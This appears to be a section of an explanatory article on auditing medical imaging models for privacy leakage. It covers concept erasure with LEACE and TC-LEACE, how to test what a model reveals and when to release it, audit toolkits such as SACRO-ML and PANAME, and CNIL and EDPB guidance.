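### Why hiding a trait from everyone can expose it

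After LEACE, any linear score has the same average among patients with and without a tube. This equality conflicts with detecting collapsed lungs, because they are much more common among patients with a tube.

Imagine a linear score that averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. It reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. But its average is 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the others, and LEACE doesn't allow that difference. If the score still rises by 1 for a collapsed lung in both groups, the only way to equalise the averages is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77:

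| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The score now barely differs between a treated patient with a collapsed lung and a patient with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also use the score to infer whether the patient has a tube, because among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 0.77 lower.

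The first problem appeared in the experiment. After LEACE, a linear classifier distinguished untreated collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither condition at an AUROC of 0.81, but treated ones at only 0.61. Before LEACE, it had detected the treated ones more easily, probably because it relied on the tube.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict arises whenever the trait and the label are related. In that case, a representation can't keep a linear signal about the label and also have equal averages both across all patients and within each diagnosis. A stronger erasure method would not solve this. If a representation reveals nothing about the tube to someone who doesn't know the diagnosis, it must reveal something to someone who does, unless it has become useless for predicting the diagnosis.

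Some defences make a trait easier to detect by this measure. The team also tested a method other researchers had proposed for chest X-rays, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a trait. Compared with the original representations, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

The team proposes a repair called TC-LEACE, a "task-conditional" version of LEACE. Among patients with a collapsed lung, and separately among those without, it removes the average difference between patients with and without a tube. It isn't meant to hide what the diagnosis itself suggests about the tube. The hospital needs both labels for the patients it uses to fit the method, but can then apply the same formula to new patients without knowing either label.

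| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all patients | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Detecting a tube, same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Detecting a tube, same diagnosis, linear attack | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

TC-LEACE damaged the linear classifier about a quarter as much as LEACE did, with about the same conditional leakage. An auditor who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more, because that row includes what can be inferred from the diagnosis itself.

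Neither method makes these representations safe to give to someone who wants to detect the tube, since an AUROC of 0.77 is still far above chance. TC-LEACE is therefore mainly a way to make erasure less damaging. On the face attributes, it helped only when the trait and the label were closely related. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement did not meet the team's preset standard of evidence.

The medical evidence also covers only one trait at one hospital, where only 170 patients' images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The theorem doesn't depend on that sample, but the amount of information leaked may be quite different for other traits or hospitals.

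### Running the tests

The auditor should try attacks of several strengths at each point where information leaves the system. A linear probe is a sensible first attack, and a small neural network should follow because LEACE is much better at stopping linear probes. The auditor should also vary the number of labelled examples, because in Jayaraman and Evans's hospital test, access to the model's inner workings helped most when the attacker had only 50.

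The auditor needs separate groups of patients for fitting any defence, training the attack and measuring its success. All of a patient's images must stay in one group, or the probe may simply recognise the patient. The attack can be trained on data that wasn't used to train the model. In one of *ML-Doctor*'s tests, a probe was 71.9% accurate when trained on part of the model's training data and 72.6% accurate when trained on other photos of the same kind.

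An audit should take special care with rare traits, because an attack that answers "no" for everyone can make the model look safe. In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) use labelled data to choose the threshold for a "yes" that best balances true and false positives. Their best attack, which uses only the model's predictions, outperformed earlier ones by up to 20% on average across five datasets.

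Researchers also audited models trained to make similar predictions for different groups, which should make group membership harder to infer. How well this training protected people varied unpredictably with the share of people who had the trait being inferred. Developers who make a model fairer in this way should therefore still test what others can infer from it.

The auditor can test linkage by removing near-identical images and then trying to match the same patient's X-rays from different visits, preferably taken on different machines. Some patients should have no match in the archive, as in a real search. The linkability score from the brain-scan study can summarise the result.

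The auditor can use shadow models to measure how closely an attacker could estimate a group statistic, such as the share of women. The hospital can skip this test if the statistic is already public or if revealing it would harm nobody. Domingo-Ferrer argues that such disclosures are usually harmless.

### Uncertainty and subgroups

An audit can miss a leak if it includes too few people with the trait. With 34 people with the trait and thousands without it, an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.02 would take about 800 people with the trait. Small linkage tests can miss leaks for the same reason.

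An audit can also raise false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 harmless traits at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look like a leak by chance. To guard against this, He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses in advance and required stronger evidence as the number of tests grew. For the X-rays, they also shuffled the tube labels to measure how high an attack could score by chance, and counted only results above about 0.58 as leakage.

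Averages can hide a leak that affects one group. After TC-LEACE, the linear attack's AUROC was 0.62 overall but 0.65 among patients without a collapsed lung. The auditor should report results for each diagnosis and for groups such as men and women, with an uncertainty range for each. For the smallest groups, the range may be too wide to show whether there is a leak.

### Deciding what to release

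Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how much leakage it will accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. The limit should depend on the attribute and the recipient. A conditional AUROC of 0.6 for sex may be acceptable when the recipient is a research partner that already knows each patient's sex. The same figure for HIV status would be much more worrying if the recipient were an insurer.

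If the leak is too large, the hospital can release less or erase the trait. A theory by He and colleagues lets an owner estimate beforehand how much erasure would lower the performance of linear classifiers. For the face attributes, its estimates of the main part of that drop were off by only about 0.003 on average. If neither step is enough, the hospital may have to retrain the model or abandon the release.

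The decision can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A newly published collection of X-rays labelled by race would make it easier to train a probe, and a recipient that merges with an insurer may gain new data and new reasons to use it. The hospital should repeat the relevant tests after such events, and whenever it retrains the model or gives someone new access.

CNIL recommends that developers regularly check whether their analysis still holds as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

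### Auditing tools

Several free toolkits can run parts of such an audit. ML-Doctor, from 2021, tests membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction of training examples, and model theft through queries. It doesn't test linkage or group statistics.

ML-Doctor's results also show why an auditor can't rely on one kind of attack. Models that were more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal (correlation −0.82), because overfitting makes membership easier to infer and the model harder to imitate.

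*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a toolkit for releasing trained models from trusted research environments. These are secure systems in which researchers analyse confidential records, and staff check everything that leaves them. Staff can inspect a table of results by eye, but not a trained model. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) notes that a checker who sees nothing revealing in a model has no reason to think it is safe.

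SACRO-ML can warn researchers about risky settings before they train a model. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into final groups, and common software allows a group to contain only one patient by default. After training, the toolkit runs attacks that assume the attacker has unrealistically good information, to estimate the worst that could happen.

Its attribute test removes one value from a record, tries every possible replacement and guesses the one that makes the model most confident. If no replacement clearly stands out, it makes no guess. The test then calculates

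risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of other records guessed correctly.

SACRO-ML divides an attack's success rate on training records by its success rate on other records, and reports a leak only if the ratio is above 1. This ratio measures only memorisation. If the attack succeeds for 12% of training records and 10% of others, the ratio is 1.2. If it succeeds for 40% of both, the ratio is 1 and the model passes, even though it exposes far more people.

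Newer tools also concentrate on training data. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from Meta that tests membership inference and the extraction or reconstruction of training data. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents another toolkit and finds that an attack's success depends heavily on the assumed attacker and on how success is measured, so an audit report should state both.

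The French regulator CNIL helped build PANAME, a tool for testing models, and released its first version on 7 December 2026 with the research institute Inria and two other French public bodies, as Lausson reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, the tool covers attribute inference as well as membership inference and data reconstruction, and about 30 volunteer companies tried it before its release. It takes users from connecting a model to producing a report, and its makers warn that a test that finds no leak can't rule one out.

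Such tools may make audits cheaper, but someone still has to choose which traits to test for, which baselines to compare against and which attackers to consider. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models for disclosure as "very much a specialist activity".

### What regulators ask developers to test

CNIL expects most developers who claim that a model is anonymous to support the claim with attack tests. Its guide lists signs that a model needs testing, such as unusual people or duplicate records in the training data, overfitting, and many parameters relative to the amount of data.

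One of CNIL's examples is a narrow model that predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution, using patients' locations and medical histories. Some areas have very few patients, and an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether those patients have lung cancer. CNIL considers this one warning sign enough to require testing.

The guide recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If one succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that an attacker could extract every type of data in the training set just as easily, or keep testing to find out which types are actually at risk. If one fails, the developer still has to try other attacks.

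CNIL's list of attacks leaves out attribute inference, but the list the EDPB (2025) presented to regulators and security specialists includes it. Both lists cover only people in the training data, and the EDPB's draft criteria for anonymous data also leave out inferences about people outside that data. A developer who follows this guidance could therefore test a model thoroughly without running a probe for race on a new patient's X-ray.

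Smith and colleagues say Britain's data protection regulator recognises the risk of attacks on models but gives general advice instead of practical tools.

### The need for sensitive labels

An auditor can't test whether a model reveals race without knowing some people's race. The GDPR restricts the collection of such data, so a hospital that never recorded its patients' race, partly to protect them, can't easily find out whether its model reveals it. Collecting this data would also create a new sensitive file that someone could steal.

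Testing for conditional leakage requires even more data, because the auditor needs the trait and the diagnosis for the same people. To fit the erasure method, He and colleagues required at least 50 people in every combination of the two. If the trait were a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, the auditor would need an archive of at least 50,000 patients, and far more if few patients with the condition also had the diagnosis.

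The tests may also fall under the GDPR. In its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), which invited organisations to try PANAME, the regulator CNIL treats these trials as scientific research and therefore presumes that they are compatible with the purpose for which the developer trained the model. Participants still had to identify a legal basis, restrict access to the data, keep records of what they did and not use the results to make decisions about individuals. A company that audits its own product before a sale might find it harder to call its audit scientific research.

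Auditors can reduce the problem without solving it. They could ask volunteers to provide labels, or have an independent body hold the labels and return only the results. They could also test the model on a public collection, such as the American chest X-rays with recorded race. A probe's success on the public collection should worry auditors more than its failure should reassure them, because the probe might do better or worse on the hospital's own patients and equipment.

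### What a clean result leaves open

Nobody can list every trait that a model might reveal, and the least-privilege theorem rules out a general promise that a useful representation reveals nothing beyond its intended label. A clean audit therefore supports only a limited claim. For example, it might show that three types of probe, each trained on 5,000 patients, could not detect smoking or race among new patients with the same diagnosis, though a stronger probe might.

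If a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy applies, the auditor should report it and still test what it doesn't cover.

It is unclear how often outsiders attack deployed narrow models. CNIL wrote in its call for testers that people often use methods for extracting training data only in experiments for scientific publications. Well-known studies of secondary inference fit that description. Song and Shmatikov attacked networks they had trained themselves, and Bajar and colleagues used encoders that anyone can download.

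A model's owner might not notice a real attack. Someone with a copy of a hospital's representations can train a probe on their own computer, and an attacker's queries to a model can look like ordinary use. A lack of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none occur. Logging queries, as CNIL suggests, could help an owner detect some attacks, but it wouldn't show what a recipient does with data they already have.

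Secondary inference is probably most useful to a company that lawfully receives a model's outputs but can't get people's medical records. An insurer with thousands of scores could compare them with its own customer files without breaking into any system, and might consider this ordinary data analysis.
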